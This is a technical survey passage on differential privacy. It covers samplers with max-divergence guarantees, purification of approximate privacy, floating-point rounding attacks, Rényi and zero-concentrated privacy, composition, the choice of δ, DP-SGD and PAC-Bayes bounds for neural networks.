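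Mangoubi and Vishnoi do without the grid. They assume that f is convex and changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the allowed parameters form a convex set K that contains a ball of radius r around the origin and fits inside a ball of radius R. Their converter takes a draw from any sampler with a small total variation error, adds a random displacement from a small ball, and stretches the result slightly away from the origin. If the new point lies outside K, the converter starts again with a fresh draw, and it needs at most three rounds on average.

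The displacement spreads any misplaced probability over a ball, so it can't concentrate at a single point. The smoothed density would be too low near the edge of K, because part of each ball there lies outside K. The stretching pushes the points near the edge out of K, and the converter discards them.

The target density can be very low in places, so the total variation error must be exponentially small in both d and LR. This is feasible because the running time of good samplers grows only with ln(1/ξ). If the number of flat sides of K is proportional to d, and L, R and r are fixed, the number of arithmetic operations falls from about d¹²/ρ² for the grid walk to at most about d⁹·ln(d/ρ). In training, however, f becomes steeper as n grows, and the number of steps grows as n³ for large n.

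### A sampler analysed at order infinity

*Rényi-infinity constrained sampling with d^3 membership queries* (Kook and Zhang, 2024) bounds the max-divergence of a sampler directly, without processing its output. The sampler targets the uniform distribution on a convex set K. Some private algorithms need samples from this distribution, including the K-norm mechanism, which adds noise shaped to fit the questions. From the current point x, the sampler draws y from a normal distribution centred at x. It then draws repeatedly from a normal distribution centred at y until it gets a point in K.

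The sampler needs a starting distribution with a small max-divergence from the target. Kook and Zhang begin with a narrow normal distribution restricted to K and widen it in roughly d stages, each within a constant max-divergence of the next. By the triangle inequality, the max-divergence between one stage's output and the next distribution is at most this constant plus the stage's small error. If the guarantees were only in total variation, a stage's output could have a tiny probability where the next distribution has almost none, and the ratio of the two probabilities would no longer be bounded.

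If K contains a unit ball and the average squared distance of its points from the origin is proportional to d, the method needs about d³ times a power of ln(1/ρ) checks of whether a point lies in K. This matches the fewest checks then known to suffice for total variation alone.

The theorems do not yet give a complete method for private learning. They cover only uniform and truncated normal targets, and they bound the divergence from the output to the target, while the triangle inequality above also uses the reverse direction. The sampler may also fail with a small probability. If an observer can see the failure, it counts as an output, so its probability must be similar on neighbouring datasets.

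Faster samplers exist at lower orders. *Faster Logconcave Sampling from a Cold Start in High Dimension* (Kook and Vempala, 2025) gives a sampler that needs only about d^2.75 checks for sets roughly equally wide in all directions, but it guarantees a small divergence only at order 2. Ganesh and Talwar study Langevin sampling, which alternates gradient steps with Gaussian noise. For smooth, strongly convex f, the number of steps required is nearly linear in d but grows as α² with the order α, so their result gives no bound at order infinity.

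### Noise matched to the largest displacement

In the example of the chain that never moved, the misplaced probability may lie very close to where it belongs. The Wasserstein-infinity distance accounts for this. It is the smallest w such that one can pair draws from two distributions so that the two draws in a pair are never more than w apart.

*Tractable MCMC for Private Learning with Pure and Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses this distance in a method called ASAP (Approximate Sample Perturbation). If the program's output is within w of the ideal one, measured by the sum of absolute differences between parameters, ASAP adds Laplace noise of scale 2w/ε' to each parameter. By the earlier calculation for Laplace noise, the max-divergence between the noisy program and a noisy ideal sampler is at most ε'/2. Comparing the noisy program on two neighbouring datasets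 takes one such step for each dataset, plus the ideal sampler's ε, so the total is at most ε + ε'.

Lin and colleagues again start from a total variation guarantee to bound w. If the target density has a positive minimum on a ball, every small region nearby contains enough probability to absorb a tiny excess, so no probability has to move far. The guarantee must still be extremely accurate. For a uniform target on the unit ball in ten dimensions, an ordinary distance of w = 0.01 requires ξ below 5 × 10^(−24).

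The full method first finds a rough private estimate of the best parameters, then samples from a small ball around it. For smooth, strongly convex losses, it reaches the optimal training loss up to logarithmic factors in time nearly linear in n, whereas the earlier grid method needed time of order n⁴. This result assumes the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss grows no faster than a power of ln n. Lin and colleagues leave open how fast a program can be without smoothness or strong convexity.

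### Exact draws with an artificial atom

In *Exact Privacy Guarantees for Markov Chain Implementations of the Exponential Mechanism*, Seeman, Reimherr and Slavković (2021) remove the approximation error. They modify the target distribution so that one point, the artificial atom, has positive probability k, and they let the chain propose a jump to it half the time. From any position, the chain then jumps to the atom with probability at least k/2.

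Each time the chain visits the atom, it restarts independently of its past, so its long-run distribution is a mixture over the time since the last visit. The algorithm draws a random running time, starts at the atom and runs the chain for that long, with a correction because the chance of a jump varies with position. The result is an exact draw from the modified target. If the result is the atom, the algorithm repeats the procedure; otherwise, it is an exact draw from the exponential mechanism.

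The expected number of proposals is at most

48/(k²(1 − k)²a),

where a is the lowest probability, over all positions, that the original chain accepts a proposed move. At k = 1/2 and a = 0.1 this is 7,680, although Seeman and colleagues expect the true number to be much lower. The method requires a bounded set of parameters but not a convex loss. Its weakness is a: Lin and colleagues note that acceptance can be exponentially unlikely in the worst case.

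The running time also depends on the data, so someone who can time the program may learn about the records even though the published hypothesis is private. A variant makes the number of proposals independent of the data, but its running time depends on the lowest acceptance probability over all possible datasets.

### Turning approximate privacy into pure privacy

A program that already satisfies approximate differential privacy can sometimes achieve pure privacy by randomising its output. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) proves this for algorithms that answer only "yes" or "no". Let p and p' be the probabilities of "yes" on two neighbouring datasets, so that p ≤ e^ε·p' + δ. If we flip the answer with probability φ, the new probabilities are φ + (1 − 2φ)p and φ + (1 − 2φ)p'. The first minus e^ε times the second is at most

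(1 − 2φ)δ − (e^ε − 1)φ,

which is zero when φ = δ/(e^ε − 1 + 2δ). The same calculation works for "no", so the result is purely ε-differentially private. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), the program has to flip only about six answers in ten million.

With k possible outputs, it is enough to replace the output by a uniformly random one with probability kδ/(kδ + e^ε − 1). This probability is negligible if δ is far below 1/k. Continuous parameters require a much smaller δ. A grid with spacing w on the d-dimensional unit cube has (1/w)^d points, so δ would have to be far below w^d.

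Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing*, obtain a similar condition without a grid. With a small probability ω, their method replaces the output with a uniform draw from a convex set containing all possible outputs. It then adds Laplace noise. The uniform draws give the density a positive minimum, so a small δ again limits how far any probability mass has to move, and the Laplace noise masks a shift of that size.

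For a ball of diameter 1 in ten dimensions, setting ω = 0.001 and δ = 10^(−9) gives a distance bound w of about 3, again measured by the sum of absolute differences between parameters. This bound is almost useless, because no two points in the ball are more than √10 ≈ 3.16 apart by that measure. Lowering w to 0.001 requires δ ≈ 2 × 10^(−44). Gaussian noise grows only as √ln(1/δ), so this change multiplies the noise in the original algorithm by about 2.2. In general, ln(1/δ) has to be at least of order d.

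Lin and colleagues show that a conversion from total variation to distance can't avoid this dependence on d. They take the uniform distribution on a unit ball and move all the probability within distance w of the centre to the centre itself, which then has probability w^d. The total variation distance from the original is only w^d, but restoring the uniform distribution would require moving some of the probability at the centre by w.

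Purification makes private training much faster. For convex losses with bounded slope under pure privacy, the table gives the running time and how far the average training loss is above the minimum, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Excess loss | Running time | Both at n = 10,000, d = 10, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with Laplace noise | √(d/(nε)) | n²ε | 0.032 and 10^8 |
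| Purified gradient descent with Gaussian noise | d/(nε) | n²ε^1.5 + d | 0.001 and 10^8 |
| Exponential mechanism with a grid walk | d/(nε) | The larger of d⁴n³ and d³n⁴ε | 0.001 and 10^19 |

For finite sets of outputs, Lin and colleagues encode each output as a string of bits and purify the string. With 1,024 outputs and ε = 1, this requires δ below about 10^(−39). The uniform replacement described above is the better choice in this case because it works at δ = 10^(−9) and changes fewer than one output in a million.

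### When the computer rounds the noise

These proofs assume arithmetic with real numbers, but most programs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits (53 in double precision). To produce Laplace noise of scale b, a program typically draws U uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns b·ln U with a random sign. Many random number generators return only multiples of 2^(−53), and the rounded logarithm maps these to an irregular set of values with many gaps. Adding the exact statistic shifts this set, so the possible outputs on two neighbouring datasets overlap only partly.

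*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) gives an example in which the exact answer is either 0 or 1 and the added noise is meant to provide ε = 1/3. The output 1.5 + 2 × 2^(−52) can occur only if the exact answer is 1, and the next floating-point number, 1.5 + 3 × 2^(−52), can occur only if the exact answer is 0. For noise scales up to 3, at least 35% of outputs revealed which answer was correct.

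Adding more noise does not solve the problem. At a nominal ε of 10⁻⁶, a single output still ruled out one of two neighbouring datasets almost 40% of the time. Mironov used this to reconstruct a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries to PINQ, a system for private data analysis, at a total nominal ε below 10⁻⁶. All four general-purpose systems publicly available at the time were vulnerable.

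Rounding the noise before adding it also fails. If the noise is always a multiple of 2^(−32) and the exact answers differ by 2^(−33), the two datasets have no output in common. Mironov's snapping mechanism instead rounds after adding the noise, to a multiple of the smallest power of 2 that is at least b, and cuts off results beyond ±B. Both datasets then have the same possible outputs. Each output collects a wide range of noise values, so rounding errors change its probability by only a tiny factor. For a statistic with sensitivity 1, the guarantee is

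ε·(1 + 2^(−49)·B), with ε = 1/b.

Snapping makes the answers coarse. *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* (2021) points out that at ε = 1/32, every output is a multiple of 32.

Discrete noise avoids this loss. For a count, the program can add a random integer j with probability proportional to e^(−ε|j|). Changing the count by 1 multiplies the probability of each output by either e^ε or e^(−ε), so the max-divergence is exactly ε. At ε = ln 3, the standard deviation is 1.22, slightly less than the 1.29 of continuous Laplace noise.

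A program can draw this noise using only whole numbers if ε is a fraction between 0 and 1. It flips coins that land heads with probability ε, ε/2, ε/3 and so on until the first tails. The tails comes on an odd-numbered flip with probability

1 − ε + ε²/2 − ε³/6 + … = e^(−ε).

This gives a coin that lands heads with probability exactly e^(−ε). The required noise is the difference between two separate counts of heads before the first tails.

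*The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) also avoids floating-point arithmetic, without losing privacy or accuracy. But discrete Gaussian noise has the same tails as continuous Gaussian noise, so its max-divergence is still infinite. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) describes new attacks on existing libraries and reports that Google's libraries sample discrete noise and round to a fixed granularity. The fix it proposes produces the same output as exact Laplace noise rounded up to the next floating-point number.

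Even when the noise is correct, rounding can break the privacy guarantee by changing the statistic itself. Mironov considers a sum that starts at 2^30 and then subtracts 2^(−23) about a billion times, which gives 2^30 − 128. If the first number is larger by 1, each subtraction is too small to change the rounded total, so the result stays at 2^30 + 1. One record has changed the sum by 129 instead of 1, so noise chosen for a sensitivity of 1 is far too small.

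### What testing can establish

A tester without access to the code can run a program many times on two neighbouring datasets and compare how often some event occurs. Suppose an event chosen in advance occurs in 3,000 of 10,000 runs on S and in 1,000 of 10,000 runs on S'. By Hoeffding's inequality, its probability is at least 0.286 on S and at most 0.114 on S', with joint confidence of 95%. The ratio is therefore at least 2.5, so the program cannot be ε-differentially private for any ε below 0.92, which would refute a claim of ε = 0.5.

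No number of runs can confirm a claimed ε in this way. Suppose a program works correctly except that it publishes Alice's record with probability 10^(−8). In a million runs, the tester sees nothing unusual with probability 99%, yet the max-divergence is infinite. More runs would catch this program but not one that leaks with probability 10^(−20). The chain that stays at its starting point with probability 2^(−100) would pass any feasible test. If an event never occurs in N runs, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/N. This limits the event's contribution to δ but not the ratio of its probabilities on the two datasets.

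Sampling cannot show that the divergence is infinite either. Even if an event occurs in all 10,000 runs on S and in none on S', the result shows only that ε is at least about 7.9, at the same confidence level. The tester also needs to find a revealing event and a revealing pair of datasets, while the definition covers every event and every pair.

Proving the guarantee requires analysing the code. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (Susag and Hsu, 2026) presents a tool that computes the exact probability of every output of a floating-point program. Susag and Hsu used half-precision numbers, for which the standard generator has only 2,048 possible values. They found that the Laplace mechanism could produce some outputs when the exact answer was 0 but not when it was 1, or the reverse. For the same two answers, they proved a bound of 1.06 for the snapping mechanism with a nominal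 ε of 1 and outputs between −10 and 10. In double precision, the standard generator has 2^53 possible values, far too many for the tool to count exhaustively.

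## What is gained and lost by relaxing the worst case?

Relaxed definitions of differential privacy let an algorithm add much less noise when it publishes many numbers or uses the same records many times. For example, 100 steps with ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 10 under pure privacy, but a standard formula for approximate privacy gives a total of about 6.3 at δ = 10^(−6). In exchange, the relaxed definitions give up the limit that pure privacy places on the privacy loss from every possible output.

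### The privacy loss

Let P and Q again be the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets S and S'. If the algorithm runs on S and produces h, its privacy loss is

Z = ln(p(h)/q(h)).

Z is the log-ratio from the start of the report, treated as a random variable because h varies from run to run. For randomised response at ε = 0.1, Z is 0.1 with probability 0.525 (a true answer) and −0.1 with probability 0.475 (a false one). Steinke explains that the distribution of Z determines all the usual measures of how far P is from Q.

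| Measure | In terms of Z |
|---|---|
| Max-divergence | Largest value of Z |
| KL divergence | Average of Z |
| Rényi divergence of order α | ln E[e^((α−1)Z)]/(α − 1) |
| Smallest δ for a given ε | E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z))] |

Pure privacy caps the privacy loss Z at ε, even for very unlikely outputs. A Rényi divergence of finite order depends on an exponential moment of Z, which weights large losses heavily but still multiplies them by their probability. Approximate privacy ignores losses below ε and limits the total contribution of larger losses to δ.

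### Rényi and zero-concentrated privacy

Mironov defined Rényi differential privacy by replacing the max-divergence with a divergence of some finite order α. An algorithm satisfies it with limit r if

Dα(A(S)‖A(S')) ≤ r for all neighbouring S and S'.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy covers all finite orders with one number ρ:

Dα(A(S)‖A(S')) ≤ ρα for all neighbouring S and S' and every α > 1.

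The permitted divergence grows in proportion to α, so the divergence of order infinity need not be bounded. Dwork and Rothblum proposed an earlier version in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, which limits the average privacy loss and how far the loss deviates from that average. Bun and Steinke later showed, in a paper with the same main title, that processing an output could weaken this earlier guarantee. Their version, which uses Rényi divergences, doesn't have this problem.

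Gaussian noise fits the new definition exactly, although its max-divergence is infinite. Suppose a server adds normal noise with variance σ² to a statistic of sensitivity 1, and the statistic differs by 1 between S and S'. The log-ratio is a straight line in the published value, so Z is itself normally distributed. Its mean is ρ = 1/(2σ²) and its variance is 2ρ. For a normal variable with this mean and variance,

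E[e^(tZ)] = e^(tρ + t²ρ) = e^(t(t+1)ρ).

Setting t = α − 1, taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives the formula from the start of the report:

Dα(P‖Q) = αρ = α/(2σ²).

With σ = 4, the divergence is 0.0625 at order 2 and 3.1 at order 100.

Rényi privacy keeps several useful properties of pure privacy. Processing the output cannot weaken the guarantee, and when an algorithm has several steps, their limits at the same order add up. A hundred Gaussian steps with σ = 40 therefore together have the same divergences as one step with σ = 4. Mironov suggests recording the limit at a short list of orders, including infinity. In his test with up to 100 rounds of mixed noise, 13 orders gave almost the same result as the best possible choice of order.

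Rényi privacy also survives a coin flip, made without looking at the data, that decides which of two private algorithms to run. The exponential moment for the mixture is at most the average of the two separate moments, so the limit r still holds. (Chaudhuri, Imola and Machanavajjhala (2019), in *Capacity Bounded Differential Privacy*, remark that Rényi privacy lacks this property, but this argument shows that it has it.)

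### Converting from one definition to another

Pure ε-differential privacy limits the divergence of every order to ε, but at low orders a much better limit is available. Under pure privacy, Z lies in an interval of length 2ε, and the average of e^(−Z) is at most 1. The argument with Hoeffding's lemma that earlier limited the information in one record then gives

E[Z] ≤ ε²/2 and Dα(P‖Q) ≤ ε²α/2.

So pure ε-differential privacy implies zero-concentrated privacy with ρ = ε²/2.

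The best possible limit at each order comes from Steinke (2024), in *Tight RDP & zCDP Bounds from Pure DP*:

Dα(P‖Q) ≤ (1/(α − 1)) · ln[(e^(αε) + e^((1−α)ε))/(e^ε + 1)].

The proof starts from the fact that the ratio p/q always lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε and has average 1 under Q. We can replace each value of the ratio at random with one of these two extremes, using probabilities that make the average equal to the original value. Because x^α is convex, this cannot decrease the average of (p/q)^α. The new ratio takes only two values and is the ratio for randomised response. At ε = 1, the resulting bound is 0.735 at order 2 and 0.965 at order 10, whereas ε²α/2 gives 1 and 5.

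The smallest valid ρ is ε·(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is ε times the sharp bound on total variation. For small ε this is almost the same as ε²/2, but at ε = 4 it is about 3.9, while ε²/2 is 8.

Markov's inequality converts a limit at a finite order into approximate privacy. If Dα(P‖Q) ≤ r, then

P[Z > ε'] ≤ E[e^((α−1)Z)]/e^((α−1)ε') ≤ e^((α−1)(r−ε')).

The right-hand side equals δ when ε' = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), so the algorithm is (ε', δ)-differentially private. Under zero-concentrated privacy, r is ρα and we can choose the order freely. The best choice gives

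ε' = ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/δ)).

A bound on the Rényi divergence at a finite order, however high, does not imply pure privacy. An outcome with probability η under P and ratio M adds only η·M^(α−1) to the exponential moment. At order 10, an outcome with a ratio of ten billion and a probability of 10^(−91) adds 0.1, which raises the divergence by at most about 0.01. A rarer outcome can have a larger ratio and add the same amount, so a bound at order 10 does not limit the largest ratio.

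For this reason, the guarantee weakens as events become less likely. Mironov uses the inequality

P(E) ≤ (e^r · Q(E))^((α−1)/α).

Under Rényi privacy of order 10 with r = 0.1, an event of probability 0.5 can rise to at most 0.586 on a neighbouring dataset, a factor of 1.17. An event of probability one in a million can become up to 4.4 times as likely. Pure privacy with ε = 0.1 limits both factors to 1.105. But if an event is impossible on one dataset, Rényi privacy still requires it to be impossible on the neighbouring one, whereas approximate privacy allows it a probability of up to δ.

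### A hundred steps at ε = 0.1

Suppose an analysis has k = 100 steps, each purely private with ε = 0.1. The advanced composition theorem, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010, gives a total of

ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

At δ = 10^(−6) this is 5.26 + 1.05 ≈ 6.3. Later results lower it further.

| Method | Total ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the limits | 10 | 0 |
| Advanced composition, 2010 formula | 6.3 | 10^(−6) |
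| Zero-concentrated privacy, simple conversion | 5.8 | 10^(−6) |
| Zero-concentrated privacy, sharper conversion | 5.2 | 10^(−6) |
| Exact optimum | 4.8 | 10^(−6) |

The saving is possible because the average loss is far below the maximum. The loss cannot be positive for every output, because p would then exceed q everywhere, and both have to sum to 1. In one step of randomised response, a loss of 0.1 is only slightly more likely than a loss of −0.1, so the average is only 0.005. Over 100 steps the total averages 0.5, and its standard deviation is only 1 because the fluctuations partly cancel. The total exceeds 5 in about one run in a million. It reaches its maximum of 10 only if all 100 answers are true, which has probability about 10^(−28).

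Randomised response is the worst case here too. Steinke proves that, for any purely private algorithm and any two neighbouring datasets, processing a single randomised answer can produce both output distributions. The exact optimum in the table therefore covers every algorithm with 100 purely private steps. The formulas also hold when an analyst chooses each step after seeing the earlier outputs.

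When the steps have different values of ε and δ, calculating the exact total is #P-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) instead treats the total loss as the sum of the losses from each step, and computes its distribution numerically from the distributions for the individual steps.

Whether advanced composition helps depends on the number of steps, k. The fluctuations in the privacy loss grow as √k and the average grows as k, so the reduction in the total depends on which is larger. With the simple conversion and ε = 0.1, the total is below kε only from 31 steps onwards. After 10,000 steps it is 103 instead of 1,000, and about half of it comes from the average loss. Advanced composition can never reduce the total by more than a factor of about 2/ε, which is 20 in this example.

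### The cost of the worst case in high dimensions

The same effect appears when a server publishes many numbers. Suppose each record holds the answers to k yes/no questions, and the server publishes how many people answered "yes" to each. Replacing one record can change each of the k counts by 1. The scale of Laplace noise depends on the sum of these changes, which is k, while the scale of Gaussian noise depends on the square root of the sum of their squares, which is √k.

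| Number of counts | Laplace noise, ε = 1 | Gaussian noise, ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 141 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 14,142 | 422 |

The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in each count. For up to eight counts, Laplace noise is smaller and its guarantee is stronger, so there is no reason to relax the definition. With 10,000 counts, Laplace noise is more than 30 times as large as Gaussian noise. It is this large because of the outputs in which every noise term has the same sign as the change in its count, which happens with probability 2^(−10,000). Steinke considers such dependence on negligible events the main limitation of pure privacy.

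Better noise cannot remove the gap. According to Bun and Steinke, the number of records needed to answer k such questions accurately grows in proportion to k under pure privacy, whatever the algorithm, but only in proportion to √k under zero-concentrated privacy. Pure privacy also rules out Gaussian noise, which has an advantage in high dimensions. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026) proves that, as the number of dimensions grows, no other added noise with the same mean squared error achieves a smaller δ than Gaussian noise, provided δ is small enough.

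The gain from zero-concentrated privacy is also limited. Bun and Steinke show how to turn any zero-concentrated private algorithm for answering questions about averages into a purely private one. If the original needs n records, the new one needs 5n² and has up to ten times the error.

Approximate privacy can bring larger gains, as it does for learning thresholds and lines on a grid. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) studies learners that receive strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. In one version of this task, a purely private learner's error cannot in general fall exponentially with n. Approximate privacy restores the exponential rate exactly when ln(1/δ) grows more slowly than n. If δ shrinks exponentially with n, approximate privacy does no better than pure privacy.

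### What only the maximum guarantees

Under pure privacy, Alice knows before the algorithm runs that no output can change an observer's odds about her record by more than a factor of e^ε. Under Rényi privacy she has only a statement about probabilities. By Markov's inequality, the odds shift towards her true record by more than a factor of b with probability at most

(e^r/b)^(α−1).

Mironov's formula has b^(1/(α−1)) in the denominator, which is correct only at order 2. At order 2 with r = 0.1, the odds could grow more than a hundredfold in up to 1.1% of runs. This may be a reasonable risk, but somebody has to decide that it is, whereas pure privacy doesn't require anyone to choose which events are rare enough to ignore.

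Groups of records show the difference most clearly. Under pure privacy, m records have a guarantee of mε for any m. Under approximate privacy, *PrivCert* (2026) gives the additive term for m records as

δ·(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((m−1)ε)).

At ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), this is 0.013 for ten records and 0.70 for fourteen. For fifteen it exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer limits anything. In general, this happens at roughly ln(1/δ)/ε records. Pure privacy still limits the ratio for fifteen records to e^15, or about 3.3 million, which can matter when an attacker has to choose among a trillion equally likely possibilities.

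Zero-concentrated differential privacy protects groups of every size. For a group of m people, the parameter ρ becomes m²ρ, and Gaussian noise attains this value exactly. A bound on the Rényi divergence at a single order α deteriorates faster, because each doubling of the group halves the order and triples the bound. If the starting order is low, the guarantee is lost after a few doublings.

The lapse in group privacy also makes some efficient algorithms possible. Bun and Steinke give the example of a histogram over v possible values. With approximate privacy, the number of records needed for an accurate histogram can be independent of v, while with zero-concentrated privacy it must grow as √(ln v). Achieving the first result means accepting that a modest group of people may have no protection.

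### What a badly chosen δ permits

Consider an algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ, independently of the others. Replacing Alice's record affects the output only in runs that publish it, so the algorithm satisfies approximate privacy with ε = 0. With 10,000 records, the choice of δ has these consequences:

| δ | Average number of records published | Probability of publishing at least one |
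|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | Almost 1 |
| 10^(−4) = 1/n | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10^(−6) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10^(−8) = 1/n² | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Even a δ of 0.01 allows the algorithm to publish a hundred people's records every time it runs. OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* gives the rule of thumb that δ should be at most 1/n². Another convention is to set δ as low as the failure probabilities that cryptographers accept.

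Canonne (2021), in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, discusses a similar algorithm that publishes a fixed fraction δ of the records. He argues that the definition permits such failures but the algorithms people actually use do not cause them. For example, at ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), Gaussian noise for a single count needs a standard deviation of 4.2, and its privacy loss exceeds 2 with probability only 4 × 10^(−17). The algorithm that publishes records has an infinite loss with probability 10^(−6). Both satisfy the same (1, 10^(−6)) guarantee, so knowing ε and δ is not enough to tell which algorithm protects the data.

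The defence therefore applies to particular algorithms, not to the definition. At every finite ρ, zero-concentrated privacy does exclude the algorithm that publishes records, because an outcome that is possible on one dataset but impossible on its neighbour makes every Rényi divergence it bounds infinite.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that people often misinterpret δ. A common reading is that ε-differential privacy holds except with probability δ, which is nearly right for a single pair of datasets. Steinke shows that one can split each of the two output distributions into a part with weight 1 − δ, where all ratios are within e^ε, and a remainder with weight δ. But the split depends on the pair, and Mironov points out that generally no single purely private algorithm agrees with the original on all datasets except with probability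 δ. δ is also not the probability that the loss exceeds ε. In the earlier Gaussian example, that probability was more than ten times the smallest valid δ.

The choice of δ also changes the ε that an organisation reports. With the simple conversion, the same 100-step analysis has a total ε of 4.2 at δ = 10^(−3), 5.8 at 10^(−6) and 7.3 at 10^(−10). *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) argues that a report would ideally give the whole curve of δ against ε.

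The redistricting data from the 2020 US Census show that a single (ε, δ) pair can greatly understate the protection a mechanism gives. The Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10^(−10), which led some researchers to doubt that the data had any meaningful protection. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the zero-concentrated guarantee behind these numbers to limit how often an attacker can tell two neighbouring datasets apart. If the attacker accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, the reported pair allows detection almost every time, while the original guarantee limits the detection rate to what pure privacy would allow at ε = 4.25, which is about 70%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the equivalent ε is 2.94 and the limit is about 95%, so a worst-case attacker could still succeed most of the time.

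## Do these bounds say anything about trained neural networks?

These bounds do apply to trained neural networks, but the guarantees are weak. For a network with 13.2 million parameters that sorts images into ten categories, the best such bound limits the error on new images to 75.7%. The network's training error is 64.8%, and random guessing would give 90%. The bound comes from Rényi privacy because the standard private method for training networks has infinite max-divergence.

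### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

A neural network computes its predictions using a long list of numerical parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains it in many steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) on a batch of records and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

Adding noise only to the final parameters would require a limit on how much one record can change them over thousands of steps. For most networks nobody has a useful limit of this kind, and noise chosen for the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, therefore protect each step separately. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, repeats four operations:

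1. Put each record in the batch with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch, and shorten it to length C if it is longer.
3. Add up these clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters a small step against the result.

Clipping caps each record's contribution at C, and σ sets the noise relative to that cap. More elaborate update rules give the same guarantee if they use the data only through the noisy sums, because they are then processing output that is already private. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes DP-SGD as the standard technique for private deep learning.

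With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues obtain ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 10^(−5), where neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one record. The advanced composition theorem would give ε ≈ 9.34. Their bound is smaller because they track exponential moments of the privacy loss, which is equivalent to tracking Rényi divergences.

DP-SGD has no pure differential privacy guarantee because it uses Gaussian noise. Laplace noise would give one, but at every step each coordinate would need noise on the scale of the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. For a gradient of length C with d coordinates, that sum can reach C√d, or about 1,100C for a network with 1.2 million parameters.

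### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the population error of a randomised predictor, which draws a network from some distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Before seeing the data, we fix a prior P over networks. We may then choose Q in any way we like, using all the data. Let a be the average training error of a network drawn from Q, and b its average population error. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, state the classical result for n independent records. With probability at least 1 − β, every Q satisfies

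kl(a‖b) ≤ [D₁(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/β)]/n,

where kl(a‖b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b.

The proof starts with a single fixed network, for which the average of e^(n·kl(a‖b)) over random samples is at most 2√n. The prior doesn't depend on the sample, so the same limit holds on average for networks drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P then stays below 2√n/β except with probability β. To pass from P to Q, we use the fact that for any function f,

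E_Q[f] ≤ D₁(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f].

Setting f = n·kl(a‖b) for each network, and using the convexity of kl, gives the bound.

The certified error is the largest b that satisfies the inequality, which a computer can find numerically. The certified error depends strongly on the training error. If the right-hand side is 0.1, a training error of zero gives a certified error of 0.095, and a training error of 0.5 gives 0.71.

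The main obstacle is the KL divergence. Suppose P and Q are both Gaussian with the same standard deviation in every coordinate, and training moves each parameter by a tenth of that standard deviation. Each parameter then contributes 0.005 nats, so 13.2 million parameters contribute 66,000 nats. With 50,000 records, that is 1.32 nats per record, which gives a certified error of 73% even if the training error is zero. A prior fixed in advance is usually centered on random parameters, and useful training has to move away from them.

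One remedy is to train the prior on part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) reports results with this kind of prior. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the certified error was 1.5% and the test error 1%. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour images in ten categories, they were 18% and 14.6%. But García-Pérez and colleagues point out that on CIFAR-10 the second stage barely moves Q from the prior and does not improve performance. The procedure then amounts to training on one part of the data and testing on the other, and the bound does not explain why the first stage avoided overfitting the records it was trained on.

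### Paying for a prior learned from the same data

Max-information allows the prior to use every record that enters the bound. For a fixed prior, call a sample bad if some Q violates the inequality with failure probability β'. A sample is bad with probability at most β'. Now let an algorithm choose the prior from the sample itself, and let k be its (β/2)-approximate max-information. By the earlier inequality for bad events, the sample is bad for the chosen prior with probability at most

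e^k · β' + β/2.

This equals β if β' = (β/2)·e^(−k). Substituting this value into the PAC-Bayes bound gives

kl(a‖b) ≤ [D₁(Q‖P) + k + ln(4√n/β)]/n.

Learning the prior from the data therefore adds k/n to the right-hand side. Only the choice of the prior has to be private, so the final distribution Q can come from ordinary training, in which case the resulting network has no privacy guarantee.

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, proved this for priors with pure ε-differential privacy. With the 2015 bound on max-information, the extra term is

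ε²/2 + ε·√(ln(4/β)/(2n)).

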